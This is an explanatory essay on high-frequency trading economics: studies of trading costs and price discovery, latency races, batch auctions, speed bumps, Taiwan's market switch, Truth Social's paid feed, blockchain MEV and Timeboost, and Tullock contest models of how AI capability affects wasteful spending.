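Investors gain from fast trading when it makes buying and selling cheaper or brings prices closer to what shares are worth. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes the early evidence on trading costs as largely favourable. But much of that evidence concerns computers replacing human traders, and firms' computers now race each other.

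### Cheaper trading

Until 2003, clerks at the New York Stock Exchange typed in the best bid and ask for each share and could barely keep up. The exchange then introduced "autoquote", software that published a new quote whenever the order book changed. It started with six heavily traded shares on 29 January and reached the last group on 27 May. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) used this gradual schedule to study algorithmic trading, which includes HFT but also the programs pension funds use to split large purchases into small orders. The paper could compare shares with and without autoquote on the same day, so market-wide news would not distort the result.

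The study followed 1,082 stocks from December 2002 to July 2003. In the largest fifth of companies, electronic messages increased by about 50% as autoquote was introduced, a sign that trading programs had become more active. The effective spread on these stocks fell by 0.17 basis points, or about 5% of its average level. It fell by slightly more in the next two fifths by size, but the study found no reliable effect for the smallest companies.

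Trading became cheaper because liquidity providers' programs could replace an out-of-date offer before anyone took advantage of it. Hendershott and his co-authors measured algorithmic trading by the value of shares traded per electronic message, which falls as programs become more active. In the largest companies, each $100 fall in that value reduced providers' losses to better-informed traders by 0.53 basis points. The effective spread fell by only 0.18 basis points, and the providers kept the other 0.35. The researchers had expected competition to reduce providers' income, and suspected that it didn't because few firms had good algorithms in 2003.

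A change in message fees in Canada led HFT firms to trade much less. Malinova, Park and Riordan found that spreads then widened and small investors paid more to trade, according to *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2013).

Spreads on New York shares fell sharply after 2001 but were levelling off by the end of 2005, five years before Spread Networks opened its cable. Message traffic kept growing, from about 35 messages a minute to 250 in the largest companies' shares over the same period. Most of the fall in spreads that Hendershott and his co-authors observed therefore came before the race for milliseconds. This doesn't prove that later gains in speed were useless, because many spreads had reached one cent, the smallest the exchange allowed.

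### More accurate prices

Nasdaq gave Brogaard and his co-authors records of trades in 120 stocks during 2008 and 2009, showing which trades involved any of 26 HFT firms. These firms accounted for about 42% of trading in large companies and 18% in small ones. The researchers divided each second's price change into a lasting part, which they treated as information, and a temporary part, which they treated as error.

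Suppose a pension fund sells so many shares that the price drops from $50 to $49.90, then recovers when the fund has finished. A trader who buys during the dip helps correct the price and gets the fund a better deal. If the price instead drops because the company has lost a major customer, the fall will last, and a trader who sells early helps the price reach its new level.

HFT firms tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary errors. In large companies' stocks, $10,000 of unexpected net buying by these firms was associated with a lasting price rise of 0.21 basis points. The pattern also held on the most volatile days, when the firms provided a slightly larger share of liquidity than usual. Their revenue after exchange fees was modest, at about 43 cents for every $10,000 traded.

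The study couldn't show how prices would have moved without these firms, since other traders might have corrected the same errors. The firms' trades also predicted price changes only three or four seconds ahead. Brogaard and colleagues acknowledge that if the information would have become public anyway, the gain to society may be small or even negative, as with Hirshleifer's foreknowledge. But they point out that some of the information might not have reached prices if nobody had a reason to look for it.

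Researchers disagree about how HFT firms improve prices. In Brogaard and his co-authors' Nasdaq data, the firms improved prices by taking other traders' offers, while their own standing offers tended to lose money to better-informed traders. A later study presented at Imperial College London found that HFT firms accounted for 60% to 80% of price discovery, mainly through the offers they posted. One reason for the difference is that the Nasdaq data include only trades, but a firm can also update a price in response to news by changing its offer before anyone trades. If most price discovery happens that way, prices could stay accurate without sniping.

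### Benefits outside the market

A narrower spread is partly a transfer from liquidity providers to investors. Society gains when providing liquidity takes fewer resources, or when cheaper trading allows useful trades that would not otherwise happen. A retiree who would gain 3 cents a share by selling, before trading costs, keeps her shares if the trade costs 4 cents a share. If the cost falls to 1 cent, she sells and is 2 cents a share better off.

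Cheaper trading can also help companies raise money. If an investor expects to sell a share after a year, and selling costs 1% of its value, she needs the share to earn about a percentage point more than if selling were free. She will therefore pay less for new shares, so the company will raise less by issuing them.

Accurate prices help investors and managers decide where money should go. If a retailer's share price falls after it announces an expansion, its managers may reconsider. Research that brings new facts into the price improves such decisions, but having the price change a few seconds sooner hardly does.

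### When rain slowed the fastest traders

Heavy rain and snow disrupt microwave links, so the firms that use them have to switch to slower fibre-optic cable. In *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining*, Shkilko and Sokolov (2020) used these disruptions to test the effect of a small speed advantage. They studied 2011 and 2012, when only a few firms had microwave access between Chicago and New York. When it rained or snowed, New York prices reacted to Chicago two milliseconds later than usual, exactly the difference in transmission time between microwave and fibre. Liquidity providers' losses to better-informed traders fell by up to 6.7%, and trading costs fell by up to 5.2%.

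In the 2016 draft, Shkilko and Sokolov combined records from 83 weather stations with trading data for 100 exchange-traded funds. The heaviest episodes of rain lasted 49 minutes on average. The result held when the study used only rain in Ohio, which all the microwave routes crossed. Few financial firms are based there, so it is less likely that the result came from the weather's effect on traders' moods.

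Around the start of 2013, a microwave company began selling the latest prices to anyone for a small fee, and others soon copied it. After that, rain no longer had a measurable effect on trading costs. Spreads and volatility fell, and trading in the 100 funds increased.

These results differ from the model of Budish and his co-authors, in which slowing every firm leaves the spread unchanged. In that model, any firm can buy the highest speed, but few could get microwave access in 2011 and 2012. The saving was smaller than the 17% that Aquilina and his co-authors estimated for ending sniping altogether, which makes sense because rain removed only the advantage of microwave over fibre, and firms could still race on fibre.

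Bill Harts of the Modern Markets Initiative saw the study as support for spreading fast technology. In his reading, market quality declined when only a few firms had microwave links and recovered when access became widespread. If so, the industry spent money on towers that left investors roughly where they had started. Wider access also didn't end the race, since networks were still competing on speed in 2020.

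### Why useful technology can attract too much investment

Fast trading can be useful and still attract too much investment. *Equilibrium fast trading* (Biais, Foucault and Moinas, 2015) models institutions that can buy high-speed connections to exchanges. The connections help an institution search many exchanges for a good offer, so it completes worthwhile trades it would otherwise have missed. They also give it news before slower traders get it, which lets it profit at those traders' expense. When it decides whether to buy the connections, it counts both gains but not the other traders' losses.

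Suppose that fast equipment costs $5 a day. It earns a hedge fund $3 from trades it would otherwise have missed and $4 at other traders' expense. The fund buys the equipment because $7 is more than $5, but society has spent $5 to gain $3. A pension fund that would otherwise miss more trades might gain $7 from completing them, plus the same $4 at other traders' expense. Its purchase makes society $2 better off, and a ban on fast trading would prevent that gain.

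A tax of $4 a day, equal to the harm each fund does to others, would solve the problem. The hedge fund would have to pay $9 to gain $7, so it would stay slow. The pension fund would pay $9 to gain $11, so it would still buy the equipment. In the model, society does best when fast and slow traders share a market and the government taxes investment in speed this way. Even without a tax, offering one market that allows fast traders and another that excludes them is better than banning fast trading completely.

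When some traders invest in speed, others may also feel pressure to invest. *Equilibrium High Frequency Trading*, a presentation by Biais, Foucault and Moinas (2020), explains that each new fast trader harms everyone else and can drive slow traders out of the market. If slow traders are harmed more than fast ones, each new fast trader gives those who remain slow a stronger reason to invest. Institutions may then buy speed "just to keep up with the others", as Biais and colleagues put it. Under some conditions, the market can settle with either no fast traders or only fast traders. The model shows how overinvestment can happen but doesn't measure how much occurs.

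### Does fast trading discourage research?

An investor who researches a company needs to buy its shares before the price reflects what she has learned. Suppose her research costs $50,000 and shows that 100,000 shares are each worth $1 more than their price. If her buying raises the average price she pays by 20 cents, she makes $80,000 before the cost of the research. If fast traders detect her orders and buy first, so that the average price she pays rises by 60 cents instead of 20, she makes only $40,000. That is $10,000 less than the research cost, so she would have been better off not doing it.

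Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, looked for this effect in 54,879 stock-quarters of American data, each covering one company's shares for three months. He compared how much a price moves before an earnings announcement with how much it jumps afterwards. A large jump suggests that investors had discovered little in advance. The amount of information in prices fell by 9% to 13% for each standard deviation increase in algorithmic trading, and the effect appeared up to a month before the announcement.

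This is consistent with the finding that HFT firms make prices more accurate, because fast traders can bring existing news into prices within seconds while still discouraging other investors from discovering new facts.

Less research isn't always a loss to society, either. In the model in *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices* (Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives, 2025), traders spend too much on information as it becomes cheaper. Weller's result shows that prices contain less information, but not whether investors had been gathering too little or too much.

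### Why measures of HFT disagree

Public data don't show which orders come from HFT firms, so researchers use indirect signs. *Tick Size Tolls* (2018) uses four: the frequency of very small trades, the number of trades relative to orders, the number of cancellations relative to trades, and average trade size. These signs also pick up slower algorithms, and they don't separate programs that provide liquidity from programs that take it. Nasdaq's records identify HFT firms directly but leave out large banks such as Goldman Sachs, which also trade for customers.

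Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, trained a machine-learning model on Nasdaq's 2009 records to recognise both kinds of HFT in public data, then applied it to 8,314 American shares from 2010 to 2023. The table shows the differences associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each kind.

| Outcome | More HFT that provides liquidity | More HFT that takes liquidity |
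|---|---|---|
| Quoted spread | 28% lower | 38% higher |
| Information gathered before earnings news | 9% more | 18% less |
| Informed trading by patient investors | 9% more | 21% less |

Weller's indirect measures mainly capture HFT that takes liquidity, which helps to explain why he found harm. During the COVID-19 crisis, the association between liquidity-providing HFT and lower spreads became 28% stronger, so these firms do not appear to have simply withdrawn when markets were under stress. Ibikunle and his co-authors warn against reading their estimates as precise causal effects, because market conditions also influence how much HFT firms trade.

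### Effects on companies

If fast trading discourages research, managers may learn less from their own share prices. Yan (2019), in a doctoral dissertation at Duke University, found that companies' investment responds less to their share prices when algorithmic trading is heavier. Companies also performed worse after periods of heavy algorithmic trading. Yan attributes this to algorithms crowding out research by other investors, but an outside cause, such as trouble in an industry, could have both attracted algorithms and hurt later performance.

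In *Could High-Frequency Trading Slow Down the Real Economy?* (International Banker, 2026), Ibikunle discusses studies in which HFT affects companies' financing costs and investment, though the effects vary. Mixed results are to be expected, because cheaper trading should make it easier for companies to raise money, while less research on them makes their share prices a poorer guide to investment.

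The case for automation is therefore much stronger than the case for the last microsecond of speed. Replacing clerks with software made trading cheaper, and programs that keep offers up to date still provide a useful service. But when two programs react to the same news, being a microsecond faster mostly determines which firm gets the money. Liquidity providers need some of that speed to protect themselves, but largely because other firms try to trade against their outdated offers before they can change them.

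## Can different trading rules end the race?

An exchange that handles messages one at a time always rewards whoever is first. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges hold frequent batch auctions instead. In each auction, the exchange would collect orders over a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, treat them as simultaneous and clear them at one price.

To find that price, the exchange adds up how many shares people want to buy and sell at each price. Suppose buyers want 20 shares at $10.00 and another 50 at $9.99, while sellers offer 50 at $10.00 and 50 more at $10.01. Twenty shares change hands at $10.00. The sellers at that price split the sale in proportion to their order sizes, as Aldridge explains, so a seller gains nothing by arriving first.

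### What a head start is worth in an auction

Suppose one trader's orders always arrive d seconds before a rival's. In a limit order book, the faster trader wins every race between them. In an auction held every t seconds, the head start matters only if news breaks late enough that the faster order makes the auction and the slower one misses it. That window lasts d seconds in each interval, so if news breaks at random moments, the chance is d/t. A one-millisecond lead matters one time in 1,000 if auctions are held every second, and one time in 100 if they are held every tenth of a second. In London, the winner of a race most often led by 5 to 10 microseconds. With auctions every tenth of a second, a 5-microsecond lead would matter one time in 20,000.

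The rest of the time, everyone who has the news must compete on price in the same auction. In the example from the first section, a liquidity provider is offering a share at $50.01 when news raises its value to $50.10. The provider will usually have time to withdraw the offer. If it doesn't, several firms will want the share. A firm that bids $50.02 loses it to one that bids $50.03, and so on up to about $50.10. Since everyone in the auction trades at the same price, the provider receives about $50.10 and loses almost nothing.

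In the earlier example with five fast firms, ten jumps of 11 cents created a prize of 100 cents a day. With auctions every second, a provider a millisecond slower than its rivals would be exposed to only a thousandth of those jumps. Even if a sniper collected the full 11 cents each time, the prize would be about a tenth of a cent a day, and no firm would pay 20 cents a day for fast equipment to win it.

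The interval has to be much longer than the differences in speed between firms, but making it longer also has a drawback.

### The cost of waiting

No trades take place between auctions, so news that arrives just after one auction can't affect a traded price until the next. A trader waits half an interval on average, even if the order is urgent. Aldridge describes the total cost of batching as U-shaped, because short intervals still allow some sniping and long ones leave prices out of date.

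Economic theory supports both sides of this trade-off. According to Aldridge's survey, Madhavan showed in 1992 that periodic auctions can keep a market open when some traders know so much more than others that continuous trading would break down. Du and Zhu (2017) calculated that auctions should be as frequent as the news if it comes on a schedule. They should be far more frequent if news comes at unpredictable moments, as most market-moving news does, so that traders can respond promptly.

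Aldridge's own model, in *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026), is less favourable to auctions. It simulates 20,000 traders to compare an ordinary exchange, a dark pool and a batch auction. The ordinary exchange produced 52% more total benefit for traders than the auction, and the dark pool produced 17% more than the ordinary exchange. But the three markets differ only in what traders can see and the order in which they are served. The simulation therefore measures what traders lose by waiting but leaves out what firms spend on speed, the spending that auctions are meant to remove.

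With an interval of a tenth of a second, the average wait would be a twentieth of a second. Few investors would notice, and the delay would be unlikely to harm any factory or research project. An interval of several seconds would matter more, especially to traders who need to buy one security and sell another at nearly the same time.

### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

The Taiwan Stock Exchange (TWSE) was the only large exchange that used batch auctions as its main way of trading. It shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5 in four steps between 2010 and 2014, and *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that the market improved overall. On 23 March 2020, the exchange replaced auctions during the trading day with continuous trading.

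If continuous trading causes sniping, liquidity providers' losses should have risen after the switch. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, tested this using shares in the 100 largest Taiwanese companies. The switch came at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, so they compared these shares with shares in Korea, which had responded to the pandemic similarly. Losses to better-informed traders rose substantially, as Budish and his co-authors' model predicts. The other part of the trading cost, which covers providers' remaining expenses and profits, fell by less than these losses rose, so trading became more expensive overall.

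The increase came from the most heavily traded shares. In the least traded third of the sample, the two changes cancelled out and trading costs stayed about the same. Some measures of price accuracy improved, some got worse and others did not change. Trading volume rose, probably because snipers traded more.

Lee, Riccò and Wang studied the same switch in *Frequent batch auctions vs. continuous trading* (2026). By Aldridge's account, they found that shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices became more accurate, while large companies' prices became only marginally more accurate. The small and medium-sized companies' shares also earned unusually high returns, which suggests that investors valued the change. However, faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies' shares lost more.

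The two studies are reasonably consistent. Public signals arrive constantly in busy shares and create many chances to snipe, while in quiet shares sniping is rarer and the end of the five-second wait may matter more. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) gives a much more favourable account, reporting that the number of shares on offer more than doubled, rising four- to fivefold in the most liquid stocks, and that bid-ask spreads fell. Citadel Securities is a large trading firm with an interest in the result, and its finding on spreads conflicts with that of Indriawan and his co-authors, who found that trading costs rose.

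Part of the difficulty is that an auction has no standing bid-ask spread, so Indriawan and his colleagues had to infer one from the orders left unfilled after each auction. The exchange also introduced new types of order on the day it switched to continuous trading, according to TWSE's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024). These included the immediate-or-cancel orders that snipers use in London.

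Taiwan's auctions were also five seconds apart, 50 times the interval of auctions held every tenth of a second. The longer interval adds little protection, because the shorter one already reduces the value of a one-millisecond lead to a hundredth of what it is in continuous trading. But it makes the average wait 50 times longer. So although Taiwan's experience is good evidence that continuous trading increases sniping, it is weak evidence about whether very short auctions would delay prices too much.

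### Auctions alongside ordinary trading

Several European trading venues hold frequent auctions, but the auctions run alongside continuous markets instead of replacing them. According to Aldridge, a 2019 review by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the European Union's markets regulator, found that 99.9% of the orders in these auctions were tied to a reference price from elsewhere. About 80% traded at the midpoint of the continuous market's spread.

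These auctions can protect their own users from some sniping, but they take their prices from the continuous market. Firms still have a reason to race in that market, and providers who post offers there still bear the losses from sniping. The auctions could not replace the continuous market entirely, because they would then have no source for their prices.

In *The market quality effects of sub-second frequent batch auctions*, Zhang and Ibikunle study what happened when European limits on dark pool trading pushed more business into these auctions. More auction trading was associated with smaller losses to better-informed traders, as the theory predicts, but also with lower liquidity and less accurate prices. These results come from auctions that ran alongside a continuous market, and they may not apply to an exchange that switches completely to auctions.

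Frequent batch auctions are nevertheless growing. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* cites an April 2026 ESMA document showing that they grew between 2022 and 2025, as did closing auctions and trading directly with dealers, while continuous trading on public exchanges declined. In the United States, Cboe Global Markets got permission in 2021 to hold periodic auctions on BYX, one of its smaller exchanges, but planned to keep the ordinary order book running alongside them. As of *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), no major exchange had adopted frequent batch auctions as its main design.

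### Speed bumps

A speed bump is a smaller change, because the exchange keeps its order book and only delays some messages. IEX, an American exchange, delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds. This delay does not by itself change who wins the race, because a sniper's order and a provider's cancellation both arrive 350 microseconds later.

The delay helps because IEX can change some offers itself. A trader can post an offer that follows the best prices on other exchanges, and IEX updates it without the delay. When a price moves elsewhere, IEX has 350 microseconds to update the offer before a sniper's order can reach it. An ordinary offer doesn't get this protection because the trader has to cancel it.

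Eurex tried a different rule in 2019 for some options on shares. The rule briefly delays orders that would take a standing offer, but lets cancellations through immediately. The provider can therefore cancel in time unless the sniper is ahead by more than the delay. Snipers have less reason to buy speed, and providers do too, since they no longer need to match the fastest sniper.

The same delay can hurt an investor who isn't sniping. Suppose a pension fund wants 3,000 shares and sees 1,000 on offer at each of three exchanges, one of which delays takers. It sends three orders at once. The two orders without a delay trade immediately. Providers on the exchange with the delay see those trades and avoid a loss by withdrawing their offers while the fund's last order is waiting. The fund then has to buy its last 1,000 shares at a higher price.

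TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, introduced a delay of this kind in 2015. It held most orders for a random one to three milliseconds but exempted certain orders that only add liquidity. *The Value of a Millisecond*, by Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf, found that liquidity providers on Alpha avoided losses but trading costs rose across the Canadian market. If traders who are likely to move the price avoid Alpha, providers on other exchanges trade with more of them and charge wider spreads. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018), by Bank of Canada researchers, found no evidence of higher market-wide costs. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, which makes the delay's effect hard to isolate.

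Alpha's providers can therefore benefit even if the market as a whole is no better off. A fair test has to include the other exchanges, because some of the losses may have moved there.

### Why exchanges keep selling speed

An exchange that ended sniping could offer investors narrower spreads, which might attract business. Budish, Lee and Shim modeled competition between American exchanges to examine why none has won business this way.

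A share bought on one American exchange can be sold on any other, and brokers' computers search all of them for the best price. An exchange that charged much more per trade would lose business, so competition keeps trading fees low. But a firm that wants to win races on a particular exchange needs space in that exchange's building and its fastest data feed, which no other exchange can supply. Exchanges therefore make much of their profit from selling speed, which gives them a share of the sniping prize.

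An exchange that switches to batch auctions loses its income from selling speed, but investors like the narrower spreads, and for a while it can charge them for the improvement. Then the other exchanges copy it, competition pushes trading fees back down, and none of them can sell speed. Each exchange might gain by switching first, but all of them would be worse off once everyone had switched, so the established exchanges have a reason to keep the current rules. Trading firms face a similar dilemma over buying speed, but in the exchanges' case investors would gain if one of them switched.

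A new exchange has no such income to lose. But it has to pay startup costs, and if its design succeeds, larger exchanges can copy it and take back the customers.

Trading volume rose after Taiwan switched to continuous trading, which gives exchanges another reason to prefer it, since they earn more when people trade more. Indriawan and colleagues see a conflict between the interests of exchanges and investors, because some of the extra trades may be snipers taking outdated offers.

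America's trade-through rule also shapes this competition. It generally bars an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. This helps small exchanges, because brokers can't ignore one that has the best price. It also gives fast firms a reason to buy connections to every exchange, however small. In 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, proposed rescinding the rule.

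Without the order protection rule, brokers could stop connecting to some small exchanges, and fast firms might then spend less on racing there. But a new exchange with batch auctions could no longer count on attracting orders by offering a better price, which might protect the established exchanges. Brokers would still have a duty to seek good terms for their customers, so the effect could be small in either direction. Removing the rule would not change the order book, and each remaining exchange would still reward whoever arrived first.

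### Selling early access to a president's posts

Businesses other than exchanges can also sell a head start. Trump Media & Technology Group, which runs the social network Truth Social, launched a service called Truth API on 1 August 2026. It sends posts from ten prominent accounts, including President Donald Trump's and the White House's, directly to customers' computers. The company announced in August that it had more than ten customers, mostly high-frequency trading firms, paying $60,000 to $100,000 a month (Gibbs, 2026, *Trump ordered to reveal who is paying up to $100k*). Ten customers at those prices would pay $7 million to $12 million a year.

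President Trump's posts can move markets sharply. On 9 April 2025 he announced a pause on many tariffs, and the S&P 500 rose 9.5% that day, according to a lawsuit cited in Novaknown's *Trump’s Company Sells Fast Traders a Head Start on His Official Posts* (2026). In the sniping model, the prize grows with the price jump, so even a few milliseconds' notice of such a post could be very valuable.

Accounts differ on what the customers get. Fortune (2026) reported that they receive posts milliseconds before Truth Social publishes them to its wider audience. Novaknown says that posts become public for everyone at once, and that customers pay for faster delivery and automatic detection. On Fortune's account the company sells foreknowledge in Hirshleifer's sense, while on Novaknown's it sells a faster reaction to public news. Either way, a trader whose offer is still standing when a customer's order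 arrives loses the same amount.

The subscription fee is a transfer from trading firms to Trump Media that requires no new towers and very little labour. But if firms expect to recover the fee by taking outdated offers, other investors help pay it through wider spreads. More than ten firms receive the same feed, so they also have a reason to race one another once a post arrives.

The most troubling part is the seller's incentive to keep other people waiting. A forecast that everyone receives at the same instant is worth nothing to a trader, so the company can charge only as long as others get the news later. An exchange that sells speed has the same incentive. Axios' *Wall Street finds new edge behind Trump's presidential paywall* (2026) calls the service "the presidency's unrivaled power to move markets, packaged and sold as a subscription".

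The Intercept, a news organisation, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation are suing over the service, arguing that Trump uses the platform for presidential business. Gibbs reports that on 24 November 2026 a federal judge in New York allowed them to seek information about how the service works and which media companies subscribe. The Intercept also published its own account, *Court Orders Trump Media to Hand Over Truth Social Records* (Washington, 2026). The order could help settle whether customers see posts before the public does, but it did not stop the service.

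### Races on blockchains

Blockchains reveal more about trading races than stock exchanges do, because exchanges keep most of the evidence private. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain, and people can trade digital currencies through programs that run on it. If the price in such a program falls behind the price elsewhere, the first person to trade with it makes a profit and everyone else gets nothing. "Maximal extractable value", or MEV, is the industry's term for the profit available from influencing the order of transactions.

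On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, users can offer a higher fee to have their transactions handled sooner. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian et al., 2020) describes how trading bots use these fees to outbid each other. Suppose a bot finds a trade worth $100 and offers a $5 fee. A second bot finds the same trade and offers $6, and the first raises its offer to $7. The fee can keep rising until it takes up most of the $100. The winning bot pays it to whoever puts the transactions in order, and the loser may also have to pay for its failed attempt.

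Ethereum already processes transactions in batches, so batching alone doesn't end a race. In a frequent batch auction, all the trades in a batch take place at the same price. The transactions in a blockchain batch still take effect one after another, and according to Aldridge, whoever controls their order captures the rent.

Some newer networks don't rank transactions by fee. Arbitrum, which handles transactions in bulk before recording them on Ethereum, used to process them in order of arrival. Because transactions reach it over the public internet with unpredictable delays, a slightly faster cable gave traders little advantage. They instead sent many copies of the same transaction, hoping one would get through early, and paid a small fee for each copy that failed.

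Capponi and Zhu (2026), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, model this competition as a lottery in which each copy is a ticket. A trader who sends k of the K copies wins with probability k/K. If N traders compete for a prize V and each copy costs C, each of them sends

k = (N − 1)/N² × V/C

copies. At that number, one more copy would raise a trader's expected winnings by exactly what it costs. Suppose five traders compete for $100 and a copy costs 10 cents. Each sends 160 copies, so together they send 800 and spend $80. The traders keep $20 between them, or $4 each. With ten traders, they would spend $90 and keep only $10.

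Most of that $80 is a transfer, because the network collects the fees. The waste is the computing capacity used by hundreds of failed copies, which also slow the network for other people.

### Auctioning a head start

In 2025 Arbitrum began selling priority through a system called Timeboost. Every minute, traders submit secret bids for an express lane. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. For the next 60 seconds, the winner's transactions go through without delay, while Arbitrum holds everyone else's for 200 milliseconds. The payment goes to the organisation that governs the network, and the winner may resell access to the lane.

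The table applies this to the example of five traders and assumes a head start too long for any rival to overcome. The winner then needs to send only one copy. Priority is worth $99.90 to each trader, so each bids that amount and the winner pays it.

| | Race | Auction |
|---|---|---|
| Copies sent | 800 | 1 |
| Spent on copies | $80 | $0.10 |
| Paid for priority | $0 | $99.90 |
| Kept by the traders | $20 | $0 |

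A shorter head start would leave rivals some chance of winning, so they would still send some copies. Capponi and Zhu prove that total effort falls in that case too. The auction winner puts more effort into the race than each loser, but the losers cut back enough to outweigh this. The network earns more than before, even though it collects fewer fees from failed transactions. In their model, giving several traders priority can reduce waste further when many are competing.

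Capponi and Zhu tested these predictions by comparing Arbitrum, before and after it adopted Timeboost, with similar networks that didn't adopt it. Relative to those networks, Arbitrum's duplicate transactions fell and its revenue rose. Traders without priority failed more often when they competed for the same opportunity. Capponi and Zhu also cite a descriptive study by Messias and Ferreira Torres (2025), which found that a few traders dominated the express lane and that many transactions still failed. The auction therefore reduced the race but didn't end it.

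Capponi and Zhu suggest that stock exchanges could sell priority in the same way. This would suit the exchanges better than batch auctions, because the proceeds would replace their income from selling speed. Society would gain too if trading firms stopped building faster networks.

Under an auction for priority, however, investors could still pay as much as before. A batch auction removes most of the profit from sniping, because rivals bid an outdated offer up to its new value. An auction for priority instead sells the right to take the outdated offer first, so the liquidity provider still loses the same $100. It has to recover that money from other customers unless the exchange uses the auction revenue to cut its fees.

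## If every contestant becomes more capable, is more of the prize wasted?

When five traders race for $100 on Arbitrum, they spend a total of $80 on copies of their transactions, whatever the price of a copy. If the price fell from 10 cents to 1 cent, each trader would send 1,600 copies instead of 160. Every trader could do ten times as much with a dollar, but the five would still spend $80 and none of them would be more likely to win.

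That race is a special case of a contest that Gordon Tullock analysed in 1980. Economists have since applied his model to elections, lawsuits, lobbying and wars. In the model, greater capability can increase or reduce waste, depending on who becomes more capable and how the contest picks its winner.

### Tullock's contest

Suppose n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V. Contestant i spends x_i and wins with probability

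x_i^r / (x_1^r + x_2^r + … + x_n^r)

The exponent r measures the contest's decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in spending raises the chance of winning. At r = 0, spending makes no difference. At r = 1, the contest is a lottery in which each dollar buys one ticket, so a contestant who spends twice as much as their only rival wins two times out of three. At r = 2, the same contestant wins four times out of five.

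Each contestant keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to expected winnings. When all n rivals spend the same amount x, an extra dollar raises one rival's chance of winning by r(n − 1)/(n²x). Multiplying this by V and setting the result equal to one gives x = r(n − 1)V/n². Total spending, as Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, derives it, is therefore

r × (n − 1)/n × V

The formula holds only while competing is worth the money. If r is greater than n/(n − 1), the formula has each contestant spending more than the V/n it wins on average. This limit on r is 2 for two contestants and about 1.11 for ten. At or above the limit, according to a result in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), the contestants together spend as much as the prize is worth on average, so they earn nothing.

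The table applies the model to a prize of $100 million. "Productive" means how much effort a contestant gets for a dollar.

| Contestants | r | Each spends | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal rivals | 1 | $25 million | $50 million |
| Two equal rivals, both ten times as productive as before | 1 | $25 million | $50 million |
| Ten equal rivals | 1 | $9 million | $90 million |
| Two equal rivals | 2 | $50 million | $100 million |
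| Two rivals, one nine times as productive as the other | 1 | $9 million | $18 million |

### When everyone improves equally

If both rivals become ten times as productive, they still spend $50 million but do ten times as much work. Their chances of winning depend only on the ratio of their efforts, which stays the same when both are multiplied by ten. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) gives each contestant one parameter for productivity and another for the exponent r. An AI system that lets everybody do more work per dollar raises productivity but not spending. If it also makes the quality of the work count for more and luck for less, r rises and so does spending.

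Something similar happens when contestants make many attempts and submit only the best. *Search Contests* (2026) presents a model in which the players' total spending on attempts equals the prize, as long as the prize is more than it would cost for every player to make one attempt. With a prize of $1 million and attempts costing $1,000 each, the players make about 1,000 attempts in total. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $10, they make about 100,000 and still spend $1 million.

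Some contests don't depend on the ratio of contestants' efforts. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) models one where performance is effort plus luck, a fixed share of contestants win, and the cost of effort rises with its square. If technology halves the cost of any given amount of effort, everyone works twice as hard. Doubling effort would have quadrupled spending at the old cost, so at half that cost total spending doubles. Effort also becomes more decisive, because it grows while luck stays the same size. An equal gain in capability is therefore harmless only if it doesn't change the balance between effort and luck.

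### When one contestant pulls ahead

If one rival is nine times as productive, each of its dollars buys nine tickets. The two rivals still spend equal amounts. At r = 1, each spends the prize times the leader's chance of winning times the laggard's chance, which here is $100 million × 0.9 × 0.1, or $9 million. Both cut back, the laggard because its money seldom changes the result and the leader because it will probably win anyway.

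| Leader's advantage | Leader's chance of winning | Total spending | Leader keeps | Laggard keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| 3 times | 75% | $37.5 million | $56.25 million | $6.25 million |
| 9 times | 90% | $18 million | $81 million | $1 million |
| 99 times | 99% | $2 million | $98 million | $0.01 million |

A large lead can also keep weaker rivals out. A condition derived by Corchón implies that a third firm will spend nothing if each unit of effort costs it at least twice as much as it costs each of two equal leaders.

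A contest with an unbeatable leader wastes the least money, but whoever supplies the prize still loses $100 million in every row of the table. If the prize comes from investors, as it does in sniping, they are no better off when a single firm collects nearly all of it while spending little. The problem is then distribution and power, because a firm that keeps winning has money to spend on influencing the rules or buying its rivals. Giving the laggard the same technology would divide the winnings evenly but raise spending from $18 million to $50 million.

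The share of the prize wasted also depends on how long a lead lasts. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) studies contests decided by a series of battles. A contestant who falls far behind tends to give up, which saves effort. Spending comes close to the full prize when the winner must win several battles in a row, because one defeat wipes out a lead, so the rival has a reason to keep fighting.

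### Paying for capability

Suppose the extra capability is not free, and two equal rivals can each pay $20 million for an AI system that makes its owner nine times as productive. Before subtracting that price, buying the system raises a firm's expected profit from $25 million to $81 million if its rival doesn't buy, and from $1 million to $25 million if its rival already has it. Both gains exceed $20 million, so both firms will buy. They are then equal again, but each expects a profit of $5 million instead of $25 million.

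The contest itself still uses up $50 million, but buying the systems brings total spending to $90 million. Some of the added $40 million may be profit for the seller, which is a transfer. The rest pays for chips, electricity and engineers without changing who wins.

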